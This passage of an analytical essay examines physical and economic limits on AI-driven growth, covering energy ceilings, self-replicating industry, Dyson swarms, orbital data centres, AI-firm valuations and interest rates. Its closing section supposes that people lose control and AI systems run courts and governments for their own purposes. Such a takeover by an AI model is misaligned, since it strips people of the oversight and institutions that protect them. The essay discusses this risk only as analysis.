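| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44.1 | 1,544 | 219 | 117 | 44 |

Even at an ordinary growth rate of 2 percent a year, energy use would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years. A bounded boom would reach that level in about two centuries.

These times hold only if energy use grows as fast as economic output, but the energy used per dollar of output has been falling by roughly 1 to 2 percent a year. If it fell by 1 percent a year forever, an economy growing at 2 percent would need all of the Sun's energy after about 3,100 years instead of 1,500. At 30 percent growth, the same efficiency gains would delay that point by only four years, from 117 years to 121.

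A stronger objection is that value can grow without using more energy, because people will pay more for a better drug or film that takes no more energy to make. The textbook chapter *Economic Growth Limits* acknowledges that economists are quick to criticise the idea of a physical limit, but concludes that economic growth can't continue at any significant rate once physical growth stops. The physicist Tom Murphy has defended this conclusion by arguing that if the economy kept growing on a fixed supply of energy, energy would become an ever smaller share of spending, until one ordinary person could afford to buy all of it. Since everybody needs energy, its price would rise long before then. This is a good argument against endless growth in value, but it doesn't establish when growth would stop, and value might outgrow energy a hundredfold before the limit mattered.

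### Machines that build machines

Reaching even the lowest of these limits within a few decades would require industry to expand far faster than it ever has. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that it could. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If AI and robots did all the work, an economy could reinvest most of its output.

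Binder estimated the resulting growth from American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He added the equipment and buildings each industry needs, how fast they wear out, and the robots and computers that would replace its workers. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

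Each industry limits that rate, because it has to make enough of its own product to build more of itself. Binder calls the time this takes the "payback time". Steel mills take about 18 days to produce the steel needed to replace themselves and their share of the supply chain, so steel alone would allow very fast growth. Electricity from today's solar panels has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which rules out doubling in less than 13 months. The whole economy grows more slowly than its slowest industry would allow, because industries need one another's output.

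The main results, from Binder's essay and from *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, assume full automation but no other new technology:

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and the economy reinvests everything | about 11 months |
| Factories keep their present hours, and replacing workers costs ten times as much | just over 2 years |
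| The economy reinvests half its output | 20 months |
| Electricity replaces fossil fuels at today's costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |

The cost of robots has little effect on these results. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time in *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay for Forethought. They estimated that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current technology, and that much smaller machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

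Growth this fast couldn't start immediately, because the economy has too few robots and too few machines to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output now doubles about every three years. Until suppliers expanded, a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output.

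Better technology could eventually shorten the doubling time. The fourth post in Binder's series describes a solar panel made of thin plastic film. It is designed to last only one year, since newer panels would soon outnumber it in a fast-growing economy. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. With factories, construction delays and transport included, energy production could double in ten days to a month. This is a limit set by one industry, not a forecast, and Binder thinks robots and chips might take longer to reproduce. His design also relies on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, not a year.

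### What could slow it down

Chips are the most obvious weak point in Binder's estimate for present technology. A reader of his first post suggested that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck, since it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips would make up too little of total capital to slow growth much, but he hadn't studied them in detail and accepted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. His tables average over whole industries, so they can't show what happens if everything depends on one machine that only one company knows how to make.

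Raw materials are less of a problem at first. Mining accounts for about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly. Oil is the exception, since building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of what remains. Much later, metals would run short too. Increasing power fifty-fold with Binder's lightweight solar power system would take about 900 million tonnes of copper, just under known reserves. Covering all land with the system would take 5.3 billion tonnes, several times known resources.

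Waste heat could limit growth on Earth before copper does. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, but nuclear power and electricity beamed down from space add extra heat. If that heat reached 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or about 60 times present energy use, it would warm the planet by roughly 2°C. Energy use growing at 30 percent a year would reach that level in 16 years.

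Construction time slows growth but doesn't stop it. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. A long wait sacrifices more output in a fast-growing economy, because the materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have produced more machines elsewhere. Even with these delays included, Binder calculates a doubling time well under two years.

Governments could also forbid or restrict automation. Binder thinks such limits would be hard to sustain, because any country that allowed automation would soon become much richer and better armed than its rivals. But that depends on the country having, or being able to import, the chips, machines and minerals it needs. Countries that control a scarce part of the supply chain could slow everyone else down.

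Another reader asked who would buy so much. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and ten times is less than four doublings. People would probably find new things to want, and governments might put much of the output into weapons, but consumer demand alone doesn't explain why an economy would double 44 times. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast episode with Binder. A user who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That is a fair reading, because Binder assumes AI that can do all human work and then calculates what industry could do with it.

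### A swarm around the Sun, then probes to other galaxies

Growth beyond what Earth's share of sunlight can power would require industry in space. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might capture most of the Sun's output and use it to reach other galaxies. They proposed taking apart the planet Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

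The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the electricity to mine the planet and launch material into space, where other machines turn it into more collectors. These beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors deliver a third of the energy that reaches them, a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, half the planet is usable, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

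The swarm would then power a launcher for self-replicating probes. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid or planet at its destination. The launcher supplies the speed, so the probe needs fuel only for slowing down. In the fusion version, a 30-gram replicator needs a 15-tonne probe, which leaves at 80 percent of the speed of light. Sending two to each of 762 million galaxies takes

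(9.0 × 10²⁰ joules per probe) × (1.52 × 10⁹ probes) = 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules

The launcher wastes half its energy, which doubles the amount required. The swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output, or about 1.27 × 10²⁶ watts, so it would have to run for 21,600 seconds, the six hours in the paper's title.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies targeted | Swarm time with 30-gram replicators | With 500-tonne replicators |
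|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80 percent | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The project depends on the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg took the 500-tonne figure from a detailed 1980 design. They based the 30-gram figure on living things, since an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and automate any task. Nobody has built a machine of either size that can copy itself from raw rock. The paper shows that known physics probably allows such a project, but gives little reason to expect it by any particular date.

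Armstrong and Sandberg set aside motive in these calculations because they wanted to know why we see no aliens. They estimate that civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. We see no sign that any did. Civilisations may be extremely rare, but expansion may also be harder than the paper suggests, or few civilisations may choose it.

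### Why space does not allow endless exponential growth

The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If each gave as much power as the Sun, an economy already using all the Sun's power would need all the galaxy's power after only 38 more doublings. If it doubled every year, that would take 38 years, and by then its fastest ships could have reached only the nearest stars.

No expansion can go faster than light, so after *t* years a civilisation can control at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years. Its volume is proportional to *t*³, so the yearly growth rate of that volume is

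3*t*² / *t*³ = 3/*t*

After 100 years the volume grows by 3 percent a year, after 1,000 years by 0.3 percent, and after 10,000 years by 0.03 percent. After about 150 years, territory grows too slowly to keep up with today's ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. Real expansion would fall behind even sooner, because stars aren't spread evenly. The Milky Way is a thin disc, so a civilisation that had filled its thickness could only spread sideways, and there are very few stars between galaxies.

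The number of galaxies within reach is also finite, because the universe's accelerating expansion is carrying distant ones away too fast for us to catch. At 99 percent of the speed of light, probes from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If they all resembled ours, and every star gave off as much power as the Sun, their total power would be about 114 doublings above present human use. Energy use growing at 2 percent a year would reach that total within 4,000 years, but the probes would take billions of years to reach all those galaxies.

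Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used similar arithmetic in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky concluded that the last two centuries of growth, which feel normal, have to be a brief period in history.

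The economist Robin Hanson made the same point in a 2009 essay, *Limits to Growth*. He assumed that the economy doubles every 15 years, which would multiply it by about 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. His calculation is also the best reply to the claim that value can grow without energy. Better designs can make a kilogram of matter much more valuable, as they have with silicon, but it is hard to believe they could make each atom worth 10¹³⁰ of today's world economies.

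Both paths therefore level off. A normal industry stops growing quickly when its customers' budgets do. An economy on the post-singularity path could first become trillions of times larger, but it would eventually grow more slowly than ours does now.

### Data centres in orbit

Some AI companies already plan to move part of their computing into space. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites for its Starmind project. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports that each would carry an average of 175 kilowatts of computing. The full constellation would use 175 gigawatts, about three times the average power use of all the world's data centres in 2025. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by 2033 and the last by November 2040.

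The computing hardware flown so far is tiny by comparison. Starcloud, a startup, ran an advanced AI chip on a satellite in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million*. *Will we really put data centers in space* reports that a constellation of 12 computing satellites has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model. On 1 October 2026, Beals (2026) announced the launch of Google's first test satellite in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar panels, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google plans to test laser links between two more satellites in 2027.

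SpaceX hasn't launched a Starmind satellite yet. The Straits Times reports that Elon Musk promised the first for the fourth quarter of 2027, while Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) gives the third quarter. Nvidia unveiled a computer for the satellites on 1 December. According to *The heart of Starmind*, SpaceX aims to fly its Starship rocket 30 times a day by 2030. The company's record is 165 orbital flights in a year.

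Even 30 flights a day might not be enough. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026) estimates that an orbital data centre would weigh 41.4 tonnes per megawatt, with a range of 21.3 to 77.6. At 41.4 tonnes per megawatt, the full constellation would weigh 7.2 million tonnes. If each satellite lasted five years, as Mediasat reports for SpaceX's next Starlink satellites, and each Starship carried 100 tonnes, SpaceX would need about 40 flights a day just to replace worn-out satellites. At 21.3 tonnes per megawatt, it would need 20.

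Musk said this year that space would be the cheapest place to train AI within two or three years, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. Independent estimates are much less favourable:

- The consultancy BCG puts the cost of orbital data centres at 2.5 to 3 times that of data centres on the ground, falling to about 1.5 times over the next decade.
- The engineer Andrew McCalip's baseline for one gigawatt in orbit is $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on the ground, according to Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*.
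- *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) allows $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for building and launching a competitive satellite. SpaceX's published price for its Falcon 9 rocket works out at about $3,360 per kilogram for the launch alone.

Launches now cost $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, and Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if that falls to about $200. At 41.4 tonnes per megawatt, launching one gigawatt would then cost $8.3 billion, instead of the $62 billion to $120 billion it would cost today. McCalip's lower total must assume lighter satellites or cheaper launches than these. Even $200 per kilogram might not be enough, because the satellites also have to cope with radiation and get rid of their heat without air or water. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* calls it very unlikely, at first glance, that more than a tenth of new capacity will go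 into orbit in the next few years.

Companies are interested anyway because power on the ground is scarce. In the right orbit, a solar panel gets nearly constant sunlight and can produce up to eight times as much energy as on Earth. Satellites also avoid local opposition. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres in November. If firms do pay extra for orbit, that will show how much grid delays, permits and land cost them on Earth.

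Building Starmind would be very little evidence that industry can spread through space. Every chip, panel and radiator in these plans is made on Earth, so the constellation can grow only as fast as factories and rockets here allow. All of Starmind would use less than 1 percent as much power as people use now. A small plant on the Moon or an asteroid would be much better evidence for the kind of expansion Armstrong and Sandberg describe if it made working solar panels from local rock and then most of the parts for another plant.

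## What each endpoint does to the profit model and to the value of AI firms

Amodei's account of how AI developers make money relies on many assumptions about the wider economy. The table lists five of these and shows how well each holds if AI becomes a normal industry, fuels a bounded boom, or follows the post-singularity path.

| Assumption | Normal industry | Bounded boom | Post-singularity path |
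|---|---|---|---|
| The next model costs a known multiple of the last | Holds, with a multiple close to 1 | Holds, with a long-run multiple of at most about 1.2 | Fails once models improve faster than firms can plan |
| Customers pay for a lead | Holds only if models keep improving or are hard to replace | Holds while progress continues | A lead could be worth far more, or disappear in days |
| A few firms compete | Probably holds | Probably holds | Could end with one firm or with thousands |
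| Capital has a stable price | Holds | Fails if interest rates rise with growth | Fails |
| Firms keep what they earn | Holds, after ordinary taxes | Mostly holds, with pressure for higher taxes | Depends on governments and on people staying in control |

A developer makes money if its current models earn more in gross profit than the next ones cost to train. If models keep earning three times their training cost in gross profit, developers would be very profitable both in a normal industry and in a bounded boom, where training costs can't outgrow the economy for long.

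On the post-singularity path, a model might become obsolete before it had earned back its training cost, unless training had also become much cheaper. A system that improved itself continuously would also have no separate generations, so it would be impossible to compare each generation's costs with its income.

A lead in AI could become more valuable than ever if developers kept their best AI for their own businesses, or worthless if AI helped every rival catch up within days.

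### What Anthropic's share price requires

Investors value a steady business by adding up the cash it will produce in future, counting later payments for less. The discount rate is the yearly return they demand. At 10 percent, $110 next year is worth $100 today. If cash flow grows at a constant rate forever, the sum comes to

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

Cash flow here means the money left for shareholders after all costs, including research, chips and taxes. Anthropic sold shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At a 10 percent discount rate, justifying that valuation requires annual cash flow starting at $120 billion if it grows by 2 percent a year, or $90 billion if it grows by 4 percent.

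The revenue needed to generate $120 billion of cash depends on which industry AI comes to resemble. At Amazon Web Services' 37 percent operating margin, it would take about $324 billion, nearly five times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate. At an airline's 6 percent margin, it would take $2 trillion. Both calculations leave out tax.

Anthropic does not have to earn that much next year, but the longer it takes, the more it must eventually earn. If shareholders received nothing for five years, yearly cash flow would then have to start at $193 billion with 2 percent growth, or $145 billion with 4 percent.

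Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Swings this large don't require much new information, because a small change in the long-term growth investors expect can add half a trillion dollars to a company's value. A cash flow of $120 billion is worth $1.5 trillion at 2 percent growth and $2 trillion at 4 percent.

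The formula gives rapidly rising values as growth approaches the discount rate, and stops working when growth reaches it. At 8 percent growth, the same $120 billion is worth $6 trillion, and at 9 percent it is worth $12 trillion. At 10 percent, each payment is worth as much today as the one before it, so an endless series of payments has no finite value. At 15 percent, the middle of Amodei's range for the economy, the formula gives a meaningless value of minus $2.4 trillion.

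One way round this is to assume that fast growth ends. Suppose Anthropic's cash flow grew by 15 percent a year for ten years and by 2 percent after that. With the discount rate still at 10 percent, Anthropic would need about $49 billion of cash flow in the first year to be worth $1.5 trillion. If the fast growth lasted twenty years, it would need about $25 billion. But these figures are too low if the whole economy is booming, because the discount rate should then rise as well.

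### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more interest to persuade them to lend.

Suppose an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If everyone's consumption will be 30 percent higher next year, a dollar will then matter only 1/1.3 as much as it does today. A lender who gives up $1 now therefore needs $1.30 back just to break even, and slightly more to make up for the wait. Economists write the general rule as

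real interest rate = *ρ* + *θ* × growth of consumption

A real interest rate is one adjusted for inflation. *ρ* measures impatience, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses 1 percent for *ρ* and 1 for *θ* in its main example. Growth of 2 percent then gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. If *θ* is 2, the rates are 5 and 61 percent.

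Rates like these would change the economics of building data centres. If a company borrows $1 for a server that lasts six years and repays it in equal instalments, it pays 18 cents a year at 3 percent interest and 39 cents at 31 percent. For a power plant that lasts 30 years, the payment rises from 5 cents to 31 cents. Fast growth therefore favours equipment that pays for itself quickly, even if it wears out quickly.

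Higher rates also affect the value of AI shares. The table shows how much cash Anthropic would have to produce next year to be worth $1.5 trillion if its cash flow grew exactly as fast as the economy. Investors demand a higher return from a risky share than from a safe bond. In each row, this extra return is set so that the discount rate is 10 percent when growth is 2 percent, and the extra return stays the same as growth rises. All rates are after inflation.

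| Value of *θ* | Growth of 2 percent | Growth of 15 percent | Growth of 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $120 billion | $22.5 billion | The formula fails |
| 1 | $120 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| 2 | $120 billion | $315 billion | $540 billion |

When *θ* is 1, growth and interest rates rise together and cancel out, so a boom doesn't make a dollar of Anthropic's cash flow more valuable. When *θ* is 2, the boom makes it less valuable, because most of the money arrives when shareholders are already rich. Estimates of *θ* usually run from 0.5 to 5, which is why Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to whether investors expect transformative AI. An AI firm gains reliably from a boom only if it grows faster than the economy, which it can't do forever.

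### What bond markets show

Chow and colleagues think interest rates are a better guide, because rates would rise whether people expected AI to make them rich or to kill them. In either case, people would have less reason to save. Chow and colleagues first made this argument in an online post. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

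They later tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts for 89 countries. Over periods of ten years or more, higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates. Earlier studies had often found a weak or negative relationship, but many of them used short-term rates or estimated expected inflation from past inflation. None of the countries was growing at close to 30 percent a year, so applying the result to a singularity is a long extrapolation.

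The American 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent at the end of March 2026, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but within the historical range. He thinks markets are not predicting 30 percent growth with much confidence, at least over the next decade or two, and that an expected rise to 5 percent growth, though astounding, would be hard to detect. Borrowing by AI companies probably pushes rates up too, whether or not their investments pay off.

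A rate of 2.75 percent is consistent with a substantial chance of a singularity. Suppose the 30-year rate would be 2 percent if nobody thought a singularity was possible. If growth reached 30 percent within 20 years, a 30-year bond would turn out to be almost worthless by today's standards. An investor who gave that outcome a one-in-four chance would therefore pay about a quarter less for the bond. Spread over 30 years, that discount raises the rate by only about one percentage point, to 3 percent. A 50 percent chance would raise it only to 4.4 percent. Present rates are good evidence that bond investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but they are weak evidence against a 10 or 20 percent chance.

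There are also several reasons why rates might stay low even if investors did expect a boom:

- People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or take their job may save more as a precaution.
- New products could keep extra money useful. Someone who expects an expensive treatment that adds decades of healthy life has a reason to save for it.
- If people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer doesn't make an extra dollar matter less.

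Chow and colleagues acknowledge all three mechanisms, although extinction risk would still raise rates in the last two. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more broadly that there are different kinds of economic growth, so the effect on saving may depend on which kind AI brings.

Expectations about who will own AI could instead raise interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households whose share of automated labour depends on how wealthy they are when the technology arrives. In the model, competition to accumulate wealth raises one-year interest rates to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it. If Maresca is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

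The bond market seems to react to AI news, but in the opposite direction from the simple rule. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

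In the simplest model, this means that a typical release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or of a world without scarcity by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd response to faster AI progress. A more natural explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi also discuss, is that investors expect the gains to go to shareholders. Households that hold safe bonds might then expect to consume less even as the economy grew faster. AI could also shift income to wealthy people who save most of it, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

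A related study by Björkegren found that rates fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This would make sense if investors thought open models spread the gains more widely. But Andrews and Farboodi can't distinguish between the competing explanations, so their evidence shows that investors take AI seriously, but not which future they expect.

### Who would own the gains

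AI developers might not be the main winners from a singularity, even if they cause it. Amodei told Patel that once AI can build AI, there may be "no moat around anything at all", meaning no company would be protected from competitors. He said he didn't know what would happen then. He was describing a time long after his "country of geniuses" arrives, so AI firms could earn a great deal in the meantime.

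If everyone had equally good AI, profits would move to whatever was still scarce. At first that would probably be chips and electricity, because a robot design is useless without a factory and the power to run it. But machines can make more chips and power plants. Once supply caught up, the owners of chips and power plants would earn only an ordinary return. Land and minerals would stay scarce because nobody can manufacture more of them.

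Landowners might have to wait a long time, though. Natural resources now earn about 5 percent of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They expect that share to approach 100 percent when solar panels and robot factories fill the planet, but think it could stay low for a long time before then. Most homeowners wouldn't benefit much either. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, not from the land.

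Trammell, an economist, and Patel expect the main winners to be owners of capital of all kinds. Today, when the rich accumulate more equipment, the return on it falls and wages rise, because somebody has to operate it. Full automation would end this effect by removing the need for operators. Capital's share of national income, now between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, would then rise towards 100 percent.

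Ownership of capital is very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no shares. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Differences in saving would widen the gap. If capital returned 30 percent a year, after 20 years a family that reinvested 90 percent of its income would be about seven times as rich as one that started with the same wealth and reinvested half.

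Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage work, but they would find it harder to stop capital from leaving. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. The lower-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the higher-tax one after about a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return. A country that attracted this investment could soon outgrow the rest of the world and ignore any sanctions.

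Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that the essay's key assumptions are often unstated and sometimes absurd. One premise is that AI will be used to lock in a stable world where families pass wealth down to their descendants. That is a lot to assume about a period in which the economy might double every year, since property rights have rarely survived much slower upheavals intact.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then limit inequality. The first could be true even if the second is false. For example, if a public fund owned a large part of every country's capital and paid equal dividends to citizens, capital could earn all income without a few families receiving most of it.

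The first claim is also in doubt. Trammell himself points out in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that people may want some things, such as live music, because a human does them. If spending on these grew with the economy, workers would keep part of the income even after robots could do every job. Those still working might even be paid well. In Edhan and Hellman's model, average pay in the remaining jobs can rise as automation nears completion, even while total labour income shrinks.

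Governments could also take over AI firms or regulate their prices. They would be unlikely to leave a firm alone if its technology could determine which country became richest or won a war. Shareholders might then receive only a small part of what the technology earned, even if the firm kept its lead.

### What money would be worth

OpenAI once advised investors in its for-profit arm to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI. It also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any excess was to go to its non-profit parent. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, so its present investors have a conventional claim on its profits.

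Andrews and Farboodi describe two cases in which a future payment is worth nothing today. In one, AI has killed everyone who could receive it. In the other, everybody can already have whatever they want, so more money makes no difference. The second case is unlikely in its pure form, because energy would still be limited and only one family could own the most beautiful beach.

But an extra dollar could matter much less. If *θ* is 1 and everyone has become a thousand times richer, a $1,000 dividend adds as much to its owner's well-being as $1 does today. An investor who is confident of sharing in the boom therefore has little reason to pay a high price for AI shares. Someone who expects to lose their job and get no help from the government has much more reason to own them as insurance, but people in that position are among the least likely to own any shares.

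### If people lose control of AI

All these calculations assume that people still control the economy. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey is old, and the respondents may have been more worried than the rest of the field, but even a much lower figure would matter to a long-term investor.

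A 1 percent chance of extinction each year affects share prices like an extra percentage point on the discount rate. If Anthropic's cash flow started at $120 billion and grew by 2 percent a year, adding that risk would reduce its value from $1.5 trillion to $1.33 trillion, or by 11 percent. The price reflects only the dividends that shareholders would lose, not their lives or anyone else's, so investors could treat a risk that the public would find intolerable like a modest increase in interest rates.

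Comparing the prices of investments would not reveal the risk either. Suppose that in ten years, if people are still around, a bond will pay $100 and a share will pay $300. A 20 percent chance of extinction makes both worth a fifth less, so the share still costs three times as much as the bond. Andrews and Farboodi use this equal percentage drop to separate changes in the chance of such an outcome from other changes in investors' expectations.

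People might also survive but lose control, and the shares could still exist on paper. A dividend is a legal claim, and its value depends on courts and governments that can enforce it. If AI systems ran those institutions for their own purposes, shareholders would have no way to collect, however much the company's machines produced.
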